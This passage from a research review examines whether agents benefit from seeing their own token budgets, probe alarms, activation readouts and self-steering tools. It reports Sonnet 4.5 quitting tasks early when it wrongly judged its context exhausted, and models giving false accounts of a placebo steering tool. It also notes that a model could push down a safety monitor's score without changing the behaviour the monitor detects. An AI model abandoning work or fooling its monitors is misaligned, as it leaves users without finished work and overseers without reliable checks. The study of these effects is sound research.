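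The tracker gives the agent advice as well as a pair of numbers. For web research, its instructions divide the budget into four ranges and recommend a strategy for each. With over 70% left, the agent is told to send three to five varied queries at once, and with under 30%, a single focused one. The software agents received an adapted version of this advice. Liu and colleagues did not test the advice without the numbers or the numbers without the advice, and they had no arm with a false count. The advice would be hard to follow without the numbers, but its share of the gain is unknown.

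Their larger system, BATS, scored 24.6% on the main set of research questions, compared with 14.6% for the tracker. BATS also plans, checks its answers and starts again when an attempt fails, so most of that improvement is weak evidence that the readout helps.

### Knowing what is left, but not what is needed

A budget is useful for planning only if the agent can also estimate what the rest of the task will take. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in five models on puzzles, web searches, software repairs and managing a simulated warehouse. They recorded complete runs and replayed each one, turn by turn, to the model that had produced it. At each turn, they showed the model what it had used so far and asked it either to give a range for what it still needed or to declare the task impossible.

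All five models were too optimistic. In each of the 20 combinations of model and task, they underestimated how much more budget they would need more often than they overestimated it. On the software tasks that a model went on to solve, the amount it actually needed fell inside its predicted range 44% of the time for GPT-5.2 Instant, the best of the five, and 30% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7. In runs that failed, models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. They mostly recognised failure only in the last fifth.

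These judgements came late but were still somewhat useful. Stopping a run once the model judged the task impossible would have saved 28–64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, but would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy at judging whether a task was feasible from 25.5% to about 90%, but its estimated ranges for how much more budget it would need still contained the true figure at most 47% of the time. The harness can give the agent an exact count of its remaining budget, but the agent has to compare that count with its own poor forecast of how much it will need.

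### Models that received a token count by default

Anthropic has also used this outside experiments, in Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. It advertised the model's "built-in context awareness", meaning that the model tracks its available tokens. According to Anthropic's documentation, the service gives the model the size of its context window, 200,000 tokens, at the start of every request. After each tool call, it adds an update, for example that the model has used 35,000 tokens and has 165,000 left. Developers do not have to switch this on.

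Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) gives the fullest account of how the model behaved in practice. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, described Sonnet 4.5 as the first model it had seen that was aware of its own context window. As the model neared the limit, it summarised its progress and became more decisive about finishing. It also took shortcuts and left tasks incomplete when it estimated that it was running out of context, even if plenty remained. Its estimates of its remaining tokens were very precise but consistently too low.

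Cognition found that instructions at the start of the prompt were not enough to stop this, and it had to repeat them at the end. Enabling a window of one million tokens but capping actual use at 200,000 worked well, and the model then behaved as if it had ample room. This false budget is the nearest thing to a sham readout in this literature. It suggests that a count can do harm through the model's reaction to it, whether or not the count is right. But Cognition reported no figures for this change and no controlled comparison.

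The two companies' accounts are hard to reconcile, because a model that receives an exact count should not consistently get it wrong. Cognition does not mention the updates that Anthropic describes, so the model may not have received them in Devin. It may also have received them but relied on a habit from training instead. If so, models might ignore other accurate readouts too.

The usual remedy for a full prompt is compaction, which summarises the older parts and lets the same agent continue. Anthropic found that this was not enough for Sonnet 4.5, because the model's anxiety about its context limit could persist in the shortened conversation. Anthropic therefore used context resets, each of which starts a new agent with a structured handover of the work so far. The risk is that the next agent has only the information in the handover. Cognition had already found that performance fell when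 it relied on summaries Sonnet 4.5 wrote for itself, because the model sometimes left out important details of the task.

According to *A Harness Is a Hypothesis About What the Model Cannot Do Yet*, a summary of Anthropic's work on harnesses, the behaviour was less severe in Claude Opus 4.5, and the engineers could return to one continuous session with automatic compaction. Context limits also matter less now that Anthropic's newer models have million-token windows and its service can compact long conversations automatically.

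Anthropic has also stopped giving models the count by default. According to its documentation, only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 receive the updates, and Sonnet 4.5 is being phased out. The documentation doesn't give a reason, so it is unclear whether the change is a response to the premature endings.

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an optional beta feature that lets developers set a token budget for a task and shows the model a running countdown of the tokens left. The count includes the model's reasoning and the results of its tool calls. Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and most other recent models support the feature. The countdown tracks token use rather than remaining context, so a model can run low on budget while its context window is mostly empty. The budget is advisory, and a model may exceed it to finish an action that would be disruptive to interrupt. A separate setting enforces a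 hard limit on the length of each response.

The stated aim is for the model to pace itself and finish gracefully, but the documentation includes no measurements of whether it does. The feature would make this fairly easy to test, since a developer could give a current model the same tasks with no countdown, with an accurate one, and with one that starts from a number unrelated to the real limit.

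## Experiments that feed signals from the activations back to the model

Signals from the activations are noisier than an exact token count, and the right response to them is often unclear. An agent can usually act on a token count at once, by archiving a file or submitting what it has. Researchers have fed activation signals back to models in several ways, but mostly on short tasks, such as single mathematics problems, chains of a few calculations, or one sentence repeated fifty times. The results show how a model reacts to a signal, but they are weak evidence about tasks with hundreds of dependent steps.

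### Retrying when a probe finds an error

The simplest signal is an alarm, in which a probe finds signs of an error and the software asks the model to try again.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes of this kind for nine open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was trained on one model's solutions to 100 mathematics problems to predict, from the activations at a solution's last token, whether the final answer was wrong. On 200 new problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B reached an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.67 for the model's stated confidence. That confidence averaged 4.87 out of 5 for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones.

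The 0.95 came from the best of the five probes that Yuan and colleagues tested on new problems. The other four scored between 0.72 and 0.85. Some of the 0.95 probably also comes from recognising hard problems. When the 3B model attempted 50 problems five times each, it got 18 of them right on some attempts and wrong on others. On those 18, the probe's error scores were only 0.55 standard deviations higher for wrong attempts than for right ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65 if the scores are normally distributed. An alarm that tells the model only that a problem is hard gives it little reason to expect a second attempt to go better.

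Yuan and colleagues then tested whether retrying helped.

| Final accuracy | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No retry | 60% | 70% |
| Always retry | 57% | 67% |
| Retry only the answers that are wrong | 61% | 71% |

The last row shows what a perfect alarm would achieve. It never goes off for a right answer, so the whole gain comes from repairs. The 3B model started with 40% of its answers wrong and gained one point, so it repaired one wrong answer in 40, or 2.5%. The 7B model started with 30% wrong and repaired one in 30, or 3.3%. In the earlier 200-step example, an alarm helped only if the agent could repair more than about 12% of the errors the alarm flagged. These repair rates are rough, because one point on a set of 200 problems is two answers.

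The table also allows a rough estimate of the harm from needless retries. If always retrying corrected the same one percentage point of answers, it must have spoiled four points' worth of right answers, or about 6–7% of all the right ones. At these rates, an alarm with an AUROC of 0.95 that flagged 5% of right answers would raise the 3B model's accuracy by about half a point. A better probe could add at most another half point, so the model's inability to repair its errors lowers its accuracy far more than the probe's mistakes do.

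In the text of the paper, Yuan and colleagues attribute the three-point loss to revising the answers that the probe flagged, but in the table they label it "always retry". The table's label is more plausible, because with a balanced threshold, a probe this good would flag only about 12% of the 3B model's right answers, and the retries would have had to turn about half of those wrong to cause a three-point loss. If the label is correct, they published no direct result for probe-triggered revision, and the closest substitute is the half point estimated above.

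They conclude that the signal is diagnostic but not causal, meaning that it can detect an error but not correct it. They think the retry fails because the model revises its answer with the same flawed computation that produced the error. That fits the results, but the test conditions were unfavourable. The two models in the retry test were small, the problems were short, and the models could check an answer only by thinking again. The revision prompt also didn't include the probe's score. A coding agent that receives an alarm can run a test to get new information about the error, so its repair rate could be much higher.

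### Correct alarms can do harm too

An agent's mistakes often start with a result it accepted several steps earlier. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, reproduced this situation with chains of two to four calculations. In 900 of 1,400 chains, they replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one, for example a number off by one or ten times too large. They tested four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without extended reasoning.

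In every case, a probe could tell a corrupted chain from a clean one with an AUROC above 0.98, but its reading was almost useless for predicting which corrupted chains would end in a wrong answer. Goel and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that a signal lasting several steps would be a better predictor than a brief one, and it was false. The models' stated confidence predicted wrong answers no better than the probe did. Their ratings were almost all extreme, and answers with high ratings were wrong about as often as answers with low ones.

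In one test, the software added a fixed instruction to recheck whenever the probe flagged an error, up to three times per chain. This spoiled right answers about as often as it corrected wrong ones. The probe was so accurate that false alarms probably don't explain most of the damage. More likely, most of it came from correct alarms in chains where the model would have reached the right answer anyway. The simple formula for an alarm's value counts only the harm from false alarms. A useful alarm would have to predict which errors the model will fail to fix, and these probes could not.

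Goel and colleagues got better results when they used the probe to choose among several sampled continuations, but in that setup an outside program uses the reading and the model never receives it.

Other systems base the alarm on signals that need no probe. *Reflective Confidence* (2025) describes software that pauses a model when the probabilities of its recent tokens drop below a threshold, then asks it to criticise and correct its partial solution. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), an agent that states low confidence in its response gets that figure back, together with the concerns it mentioned, and has to respond again. Both methods depend on the model's uncertainty being visible, which it mostly was not in Goel and colleagues' experiment. In the ordinary models for which they report it, the highest uncertainty over any single token was no better than chance at detecting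 the planted errors. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B was less uncertain after an error than without one.

All these methods combine a signal with a request to think again, and the request may itself have an effect. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a design that helps separate the two. It records a model's answer, then repeats the question with an added cue such as "Wait, we need to reconsider", and checks whether the cue's effect depends on how uncertain the model was. If the cue helped as much when the model was certain as when it was uncertain, using the signal to time the request would add nothing.

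### How much of a perfect signal can a model use?

An alarm indicates only that something may be wrong. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead gave models a complete and correct account of what was wrong with a text. This feedback came from a program that checked the text, not from the activations, but the experiment is still relevant because a model that cannot use exact feedback is unlikely to do better with feedback from a noisy probe.

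In one set of tasks, the model had to write a text with a specified number of words and keep certain phrases in it. After each draft, the program reported the current and required word counts, how many words to add or delete, and any missing phrases. The model could revise up to eight times. Two other sets had rules about which words to use or avoid, where certain words had to appear, and the number or length of sentences. Jiang and colleagues ran 19 models on 480 cases of each kind. The table shows some of the results for the word-count tasks.

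| | First draft correct | Failing drafts fixed per revision (first four) | Correct within eight revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 42.3% | 99.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 42.9% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3% | 22.7% | 88.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 16.7% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9% | 6.6% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8% | 4.2% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The middle column shows the repair rate, which varies more than a hundredfold between models that received equally accurate feedback. The differences do not come from the first drafts. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 42 to 77 percentage points more often than three other models of similar size when all four revised identical drafts.

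Jiang and colleagues investigated what goes wrong by keeping a draft fixed, asking models to lengthen or shorten it by one to 50 words, and measuring the edits. Qwen3 8B changed the word count in the right direction only 47% of the time and left it unchanged in half the cases. The larger Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the count unchanged when asked to delete up to ten words or add up to twenty. Llama 3.1 8B changed the count in the right direction 90% of the time, but about a fifth of its edits increased the error because they went the wrong way or overshot too far.

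The activations evidently contain the feedback even when the model does not follow it. Jiang and colleagues trained probes on last-layer activations from just before the model began its revision. In three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the probes classified the text as too long or too short with 81–94% accuracy. Their accuracy was lower, at 62–85%, for distinguishing an error of two words from one of ten. The probes' success is unsurprising, since both facts were in the prompt.

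Llama 3.1 8B shows that a model can have such information without using it well. The direction of the error was readable with 90% accuracy before instruction tuning and 88% after it, yet the share of edits in the right direction rose from 31% to 90%. The two measurements used somewhat different requests, but that cannot explain such a large difference. Instruction tuning changed how the model used the information. Jiang and colleagues also copied activations for the feedback message from the tuned model into the untuned one. This raised the share of edits in the right direction by 21 to 29 percentage points, but made the size of the edits less accurate.

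Models also get stuck repeating themselves. In 79–90% of failed runs, depending on the kind of task, the model at least once produced a draft identical to an earlier one. Jiang and colleagues took 83 such cases from Llama 3.1 8B and deleted the earlier drafts and feedback from the prompt, leaving only the task, the current draft and the latest report. This increased the model's rate of escaping the repetition on its next revision by 42 percentage points, but its final success rate rose only from 11% to 22%. GLM-4 9B's final success rate rose from 3% to 8%. With some other models and tasks, deleting the history made it harder to escape the repetition.

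The experiment had no arm in which models revised without feedback, so it does not measure exactly how much the feedback helped. It probably helped the strongest models a great deal, since they seldom hit the required word count at first and almost always did in the end. Their results suggest that the tiny repair rates in Yuan and colleagues' study may not apply to current models. But a model can easily fix a word count once it has the figure, whereas a warning that a proof contains an error does little to help the model correct it. A readout of the activations would usually be more like such a warning than like an exact report.

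### Neurofeedback

Neurofeedback experiments test whether a model can use a readout of its activations to change the activations themselves, whereas a model given an alarm or error report is asked to change its text. The method comes from brain research, where a person in a scanner typically sees a circle whose size depends on a score computed from their brain activity. The experimenters ask the person to make the circle bigger without explaining the score, and over many trials the person learns to do so. In the version for language models, a probe or similar measurement turns the activations into a score, which the model sees and tries to change.

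In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models up to 256 sentences about moral and immoral behaviour, each labelled 0 or 1 according to where the model's own activations for it fell along a chosen direction. They then told the model to imitate one of the labels. In the explicit task, the model wrote a new sentence. In the implicit task, the researchers supplied a randomly chosen sentence, so the model could respond only through its activations while processing it.

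The activations moved in the intended direction in both tasks, but much less in the implicit one. Control was generally stronger in larger models and deeper layers. In the explicit task, Llama 3.1 70B could sometimes push its activations beyond their normal range.

The models were best at controlling a direction that separated moral from immoral sentences. They had some success with the directions along which their activations varied most, and little with those that accounted for only a small part of the variation. Their control was also imprecise. Prompts aimed at one of the main directions of variation usually moved it less than prompts aimed at other directions did. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor and control only a small part of their activations.

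*In-Context Neurofeedback* argues that a model could pass these tests without using any information about its activations. If the examples labelled 1 are about kindness, the model can write another sentence about kindness, and the words will produce the matching activations. The same objection applies to the implicit task, because the model may plan to write something kind, and traces of that plan could remain in its activations when the software inserts a different sentence.

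The 2026 experiment avoids this problem by keeping the text the same. The model had to repeat one fixed sentence 50 times and try to maximise a score between 0 and 100, which it saw after each turn. The score came from a probe for positive sentiment, moral acceptability or truth, but the prompt didn't reveal this. A higher probe reading raised the score in some sessions and lowered it in others, while in a third group the scores were random. A model that controls its activations should move the reading up in the first group and down in the second.

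The clearest pattern, however, was that the sentiment reading at the middle layer drifted upwards in all three conditions, including the one with random scores. There was also some sign of control on top of this drift. The experimenters compared the first two conditions on both the probe reading and the model's own classification of the sentence, across four models, three kinds of probe and five layers. In 45 of these 120 comparisons, the two conditions differed significantly in the expected direction, far more than chance would produce.

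But all the effects were small, at less than half a standard deviation. With a difference of half a standard deviation, a random reading from the first condition would exceed one from the second about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Qwen3-8B accounted for 19 of the 45 effects and the larger Qwen3-32B for only six. Just over half of the 45 involved sentiment, where part of the effect could be a reaction to the numbers. A run of high scores reads like praise, which might make the activations more positive even if the model made no attempt to control them.

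The test was hard because the models could output only the fixed sentence, so they could not write down a guess about the score and try it out. In human experiments, people can think of different things between trials. The study therefore shows only that four open-weight models displayed little of this kind of control under strict conditions, not that models are incapable of it.

This matters less for agents, because they can benefit from a readout without adjusting their activations directly. An agent can respond by running a test, reopening a file or discarding a plan, and its activations will change as a result. Ji-An and colleagues' explicit task also suggests that a model can change its activations much more effectively by choosing what to write than by adjusting them directly. But a model shown a safety monitor's score could learn to change the score in the same way, without changing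 the behaviour that the monitor should detect, which would make the monitor unreliable.

### Tools that let a model steer itself

Researchers can give the model a tool for changing its activations instead of leaving it to find a way itself. *Machinic Psychopharmacology* (June 2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gave Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B a library of 40 steering vectors. The researchers ran most of the experiments within two or three days at a hackathon, so the results are preliminary.

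The vectors had names such as "focused", "creative", "melancholic" and "caffeine". To make each one, the researchers averaged the activations over about 150 stories whose narrator was in the relevant state, then subtracted the average for stories with a neutral narrator. The model could apply a vector by calling a tool with its name and a dose, and could call another tool to clear the effects.

In about a thousand runs on school mathematics problems, neither model used the tools unless the instructions required it. When they did, the models mostly chose vectors such as "focused" and "creative". Qwen3-32B's accuracy hardly changed, at around 82–84%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by up to 42 percentage points compared with runs without steering tools. Some of that loss may come from the extra instructions and tool calls, but neither model improved. There was little reason to expect a gain, because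 a direction taken from stories about people who concentrate well need not improve arithmetic.

The models did sometimes steer themselves without instructions when a simulated user rejected every answer for five rounds. Qwen3-8B did so in up to 68% of these runs when the user was sarcastic, but in only about 10% when the user was neutral. The vector it chose second most often was "dumbed_down", which it never picked when it could explore the library freely. Qwen3-32B seldom used the tools in either case.

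A model that steers itself also risks damaging its ability to turn the steering off. In early runs, the models often set the steering so high that they could no longer call the tool for clearing it, and they got stuck in repetitive loops. UK AISI had to add a separate monitor that cleared the steering when the text began to degrade. An agent on a long task would need the same protection.

The tool changes the activations but gives the model no information about the result. The researchers tested separately whether a model can identify the change unaided. They applied a vector, without naming it, to an earlier part of the conversation that the model had not written, then gave the model ten descriptions to choose from, so guessing would give the right one 10% probability. Qwen3-32B assigned the right description up to 14 percentage points more probability when it had access to the steered activations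 than when it did not. For Qwen3-8B the difference was about 8 points. The models could therefore detect something about the change, but not nearly enough to decide how strongly to steer.

The models' accounts of the effects were even less trustworthy. In a placebo condition, where the tool did nothing, the models often acted as if it had worked. Any study of self-steering therefore needs a sham tool and a measure of performance that doesn't depend on the model's own account.

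UK AISI credits Sauers and colleagues with an earlier experiment of this kind, *Persistence and Introspection of Emotion Features* (April 2026). They gave Kimi K2, a large open-weight model, a tool for steering one feature from a sparse autoencoder. The model could use the tool any number of times, and each change took effect immediately. It then had to compare its emotional state with and without steering and give a score from 0 to 100. This tests introspection, but an emotional self-rating doesn't measure whether the tool makes the model better at a task.

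### No trial yet on long tasks

As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have tested an agent that reads the output of its own lens or activation verbaliser during a long task. It is therefore still unknown whether such a readout would help an agent finish more of its work.

Some studies come close to testing whether this kind of feedback improves work on long tasks. *PaaT*, the probe-as-a-tool study, showed agents a probe's reading, but the reported effect was on their compliance with harmful requests. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) finds that agents' activations just before an action on a long task contain information about an upcoming need to compress or recall old material. The signal is meant for an outside program that manages the agent's memory. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to read the activations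 of GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B just before each step, and gives the result to a monitor of their tool use.

Either reading could go into the agent's prompt instead, but it would help only if the agent was not already about to act on the information in its activations.

The short experiments may not predict how such a trial would turn out. An agent on a long task has better ways to respond to a warning, such as running a program or checking a source, so it might repair far more than one error in 40. But warnings also accumulate in the prompt over many steps. Jiang and colleagues' models got stuck within eight revisions even though every message they received was correct, and an agent with an ordinary probe would also receive wrong ones.

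## Training models to report or reflect on their own states

A tool that reads activations has to run alongside the model, and its output takes up room in the prompt. Training the model to report its state unaided could avoid both problems. Most experiments with such training measured whether the reports were accurate, but few measured whether the model then did its work better.

### Naming the expert that a router chose

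Geiping made the most direct attempt to train a model to read its own activations. He calls this ability proprioception, after the sense of where one's body is, and separates it from introspection because observers can check it. They can see where a person's arm is, but they can't directly check a report of a feeling.

Geiping's three criteria are that the state can be verified, that the text does not show it directly, and that the report changes with the state even when the text stays the same. They do not specify how the information reaches the report. He thinks distinguishing a dedicated monitoring circuit from a parallel one that reaches the same answer would be as hard as settling whether models introspect.

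He wrote twelve types of question, each about one token earlier in the conversation. Four are about the router that assigns tokens to experts, four are about the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens, and four are about what the logit lens would show at a given layer. He worked mainly with LFM2.5-8B-A1B, a model with 8 billion parameters and 32 experts in each of its routed layers.

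The correct answers change while the model is learning them. A weight update that teaches the model to name its top expert for the word "cat" may also make the router prefer a different expert. Geiping argues that a label computed from the old weights would teach the wrong skill, because it describes something that no longer happens in the network, and the model can reduce its error only by learning which answers usually go with which words. His software therefore stored no labels and read each one from the same pass through the network that it used to train the answer.

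In the first stage, Geiping took prompts from a pool of about 1.25 million and attached a question from a set of templates. He also supplied the wording of the answer, so the model had to fill in only the missing number or word. To discourage memorising, the software kept track of the most common answer for each token and question, and an example counted for only a tenth as much when that answer was correct. A penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions protected the model's other abilities.

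At this point, the model could complete a template but could not handle free conversation or questions about its own replies. In the second stage, it responded to an ordinary prompt, was asked about a token in the prompt or in its response, and replied in its own words. The software found the answer in that reply, compared it with the recorded state, and trained the model only on the part of the reply that contained the answer.

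The table shows accuracy after both stages for models trained on one group of four questions at a time. The lookup column shows a baseline that always gives the most common training answer for the same token, layer and question.

| What the model had to report | Lookup | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| **Router at a given layer** | | |
| Top-ranked expert | 19.0% | 62.8% |
| Expert at another rank, such as third | 8.6% | 26.5% |
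| Top expert's share of the routing weight | 5.6% | 8.4% |
| Nearest other word with the same top expert | 19.8% | 35.7% |
| **Next-token probabilities** | | |
| Token at a given rank | 9.1% | 38.2% |
| Likeliest token that did not follow | 14.1% | 67.9% |
| Probability of the token that did follow | 26.3% | 36.1% |
| Entropy (how spread out the probabilities were) | 21.8% | 53.8% |
| **Logit lens at a given layer** | | |
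| Token at a given rank | 2.3% | 13.9% |
| Probability of the token that did follow | 76.5% | 78.1% |
| Entropy | 18.8% | 24.5% |
| Layer from which the final prediction stayed on top | 40.2% | 42.1% |

Models named the top expert correctly 62–72% of the time, depending on the stage and the mix of training questions, compared with 3% for guessing. They were still right 45–70% of the time on questions that the lookup table got wrong, so they had not just memorised which expert goes with which word. The skill carried over to conversations longer than those in training and to questions about the tokens of an earlier answer about routing. Models from three other families, including one with 256 experts per layer, also learned it, with varying accuracy.

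On several other questions, training gave almost no improvement over the lookup table. The lens questions may be harder because they concern a calculation that the model never performs. The high score for lens probabilities means little, because giving the same answer every time would be correct for 76% of those questions.

### Does the model read its router or work out the answer again?

The text and the weights normally determine a router's choice, so a model could learn to report that choice correctly by predicting it instead of reading it. Geiping ran two tests of whether the reports depend on the state itself.

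When two experts are nearly tied, tiny rounding differences can change which one is selected, for instance when the same text runs alone or in a batch. The trained model usually named one of the two, but it was guessing between them. So in these naturally occurring cases, where the state changed but the text did not, the model's reports did not track the state.

Geiping also forced the router to make different choices. Models that had completed both stages could often name the imposed choice, well above chance, without any training on such cases. They failed when he replaced the top expert with a random one. The text helps least in this case, so the failure suggests that the models partly infer from the text what their router would normally do. But forcing a random expert also disturbs the rest of the computation, perhaps including whatever the model needs to make the report.

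### What else the training changed

Training for proprioception did not make the 8-billion-parameter model better at mathematics. After both stages, its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, changed by −3.9 to +0.2 points, depending on the mix of training questions. Its score on the harder MATH-500 fell with every mix. It fell by 10.8 points with the four router questions, by 8.0 with all twelve question types, and by 2 to 4 with the other three mixes. The 10.8-point drop is 54 more wrong answers out of 500, too many to be chance.

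One version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did much worse, losing 29.6 points on GSM8K and 21.8 on MATH-500 after the first stage of training on next-token probabilities. Geiping attributes such losses to poorly tuned training settings, and most other versions of the same model lost little. Yet the version with these losses gained 30 points on AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems, and other versions gained up to 46.7. These gains are hard to attribute to self-knowledge, because one of the versions that improved also had one of the largest losses on other mathematics.

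Factual recall also declined. The 8-billion-parameter model originally answered 68.5% of a set of trivia questions correctly. After the first stage, this fell to between 32% and 50%. The second stage recovered most of the loss, except in the version trained on the logit lens, which reached only 39.0%.

Honesty, refusals of harmful requests and the accuracy of probes on the models' activations stayed about the same. The models claimed human attributes, such as owning a toothbrush, somewhat less often. They also did slightly better on some questions about their own likely behaviour and may have become slightly more aware of being evaluated.

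The version trained on next-token probabilities is the most relevant to an agent, because a model that can report how evenly its predictions were spread might also detect when an answer is doubtful. But learning to report this one internal quantity did not give it a general ability to monitor itself. Its confidence became no better at separating right from wrong trivia answers, with an AUROC of 0.78 before training and 0.75 after both stages. It also began to report injected concepts, but it did so more often in trials without an injection (34.9%) than in trials with one (20.6%).

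Geiping's results show that a model can be trained to put some facts about activations into words. But the facts it conveyed best, such as an expert's number, would be of little use to an agent, and Geiping did not test long tasks.

### Explaining features, interventions and decisions

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* aims for more useful content. The researchers ran standard interpretability methods on a model, turned the results into short written explanations, and fine-tuned models to produce those explanations. To test for privileged access, they also trained other models to explain the same model. The model being explained was a frozen copy, so an explainer no longer exactly matched it once training began.

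One task was to describe features from a sparse autoencoder. The software inserted a feature's direction where a word's embedding normally goes, and the explainer wrote what the feature responds to, such as city names. Another model then used that description to predict how active the feature would be on each token, and the researchers correlated the predictions with the real activity.

They also tested the explainers on ordinary activations, which were not part of the training. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 when it explained its own activations. Qwen3-8B scored 0.21, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.13. A simple method that copied the label of the most similar known feature scored 0.41.

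Llama 3 8B, an earlier relative, explained Llama 3.1 8B's activations almost as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself did, scoring 0.49. Some outside models also had to learn to translate between activations of different sizes. When the researchers trained that translation in advance, the 70-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.13 to 0.34. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from sharing a representation, which a close copy of an agent's model would also do.

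Self-explanation needed less data. With 1,024 labelled features per layer (0.8% of the full training set), Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% of its final score, compared with 35% for Qwen3-8B. It needed about a hundredth of the data to match the copying method.

The other two tasks were to predict the results of experiments. In one, the researchers gave a model a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced one of its activations with the corresponding activation from a sentence about Rome. The explainer had to predict whether the model's answer would change, and to what. In the other, a multiple-choice question included a hint at an answer, and the explainer had to predict what the model would answer without the hint. The table shows how often the whole prediction was right.

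| Experiment and model studied | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped activation, Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Swapped activation, Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Removed hint, Qwen3-8B | 62.7% | 14.6% |
| Removed hint, Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 33.1% |

Llama was so poor at the hint task that Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama itself did. Privileged access evidently helps a model only if it is otherwise capable of the task.

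The explainers for swapped activations also did not need those activations for most of their correct predictions. When the researchers withheld the inserted activation but kept the rest of the question, Qwen's score fell only from 64.0% to 59.9% and Llama's from 48.6% to 45.2%.

The hint task comes closest to something an agent could use. A coding agent that recognised when it had accepted a user's diagnosis without good evidence could go back and check it. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted only 0.4% of the time that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen cases so that the answer changed in about half. The experiment did not test whether a model that can recognise a hint's influence then resists it. Li also considers it an open question whether learning to explain interferes with a model's general ability.

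### Do explanations keep up when the model changes?

Li describes three ways to deal with labels that go out of date: regenerate them continuously, regenerate them periodically, or keep the original ones and hope the model does not change much. Geiping regenerated them continuously. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the labels stay fixed.

They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if part of the prompt were missing. The training minimised

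error in the explanations + λ × drift in the model's behaviour

where the labels came from the model before training and λ set how strongly the second term held its behaviour in place. With λ = 1 the behaviour still drifted somewhat, so the researchers could ask whether the finished model's explanations fitted its old behaviour or its new behaviour.

On the hint task, the model's explanations matched its current behaviour about 88% of the time and its original behaviour 78.5% of the time, although every training label described the original. Where the two behaviours differed, the explanations matched the current one in 79% of cases. The equivalent figures were 82% for judging who was at fault in personal disputes and 63% for refusing requests. When Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original model to explain the finished model, its explanations matched the finished model's behaviour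 only 78.5% of the time, so the new behaviour was not simply easier to predict.

With λ = 0, behaviour drifted much further and the result reversed, with explanations fitting the old behaviour better. In another experiment, the researchers rewrote the labels at every step so that a chosen share matched the model's current behaviour. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels matched and collapsed at 60% or below.

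That threshold does not fit all of their results. They also trained Qwen on explanations of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour, which agreed with Qwen's original labels only 53% of the time. Qwen's explanations became less accurate, matching its own behaviour 69% of the time, but they still matched Qwen's behaviour better than Llama's. Guo and colleagues acknowledge further evidence against a simple threshold and say their account of when coupling appears is incomplete.

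A likely explanation for the coupling is that the model answers questions about its behaviour by reusing the computation that produces it. The researchers copied activations between prompts at many positions and layers, and measured the effect on both the answer and the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained with λ = 0.

The explanations also reflected behaviour that the model learned from other data. Guo and colleagues added nonsense questions to the training data, with answers but no explanations. The model's explanations of how its answers would change without a hint were then correct 90.5% of the time for those questions and 79.8% of the time for new nonsense questions. Its explanations also shifted when ordinary chat data or unusually warm replies changed how it behaved on the original tasks.

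Geiping's study asked about different things, which may explain why these findings seem to contradict his insistence on current labels. A model can work out what it would answer by partly running the computation for that answer, but it has no such shortcut for an expert's number. Guo and colleagues also kept most of their labels correct by keeping behaviour nearly constant, whereas the labels for many of Geiping's questions changed a good deal. Those changes explain why he used current labels, but they do not prove that fixed labels would have failed.

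Both training methods penalise changes in the model's ordinary output, which makes a gain in ability less likely. If such training helps an agent, it will probably be because the agent asks itself a question during a task and acts on the answer. For the hint task, the harness can already get a more reliable answer by deleting the hint and running the model again. Karvonen and colleagues make the same point about training a model on CHIVE's claims about prompt edits, and they treat the prediction task as a way to measure how much a model can learn about itself. They also warn that any improvement may come from knowledge passed along with the labels by the much stronger model that designed the experiments.

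### Stating confidence that matches the model's own consistency

An agent could use a reliable measure of its confidence to decide when to run another test, but the confidence that models state is often uninformative. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to state their confidence more faithfully, using a method that doesn't read activations. Stated confidence is faithful if it matches how consistently the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. Under this definition, a model that always gives the same wrong answer is faithful if it says it is certain.

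The model writes an answer with a confidence score for each sentence. In each round of training, it produces a group of answers to one question. The software rewards each answer for faithfulness, correctness, proper format and confidence that fits the facts. Ordinary reinforcement learning would strengthen each answer according to how far its total reward exceeds the group's average.

Liu and colleagues add a second judgement. The model also has to estimate how faithful its confidence scores were, from 0 to 1. The accuracy of that estimate is

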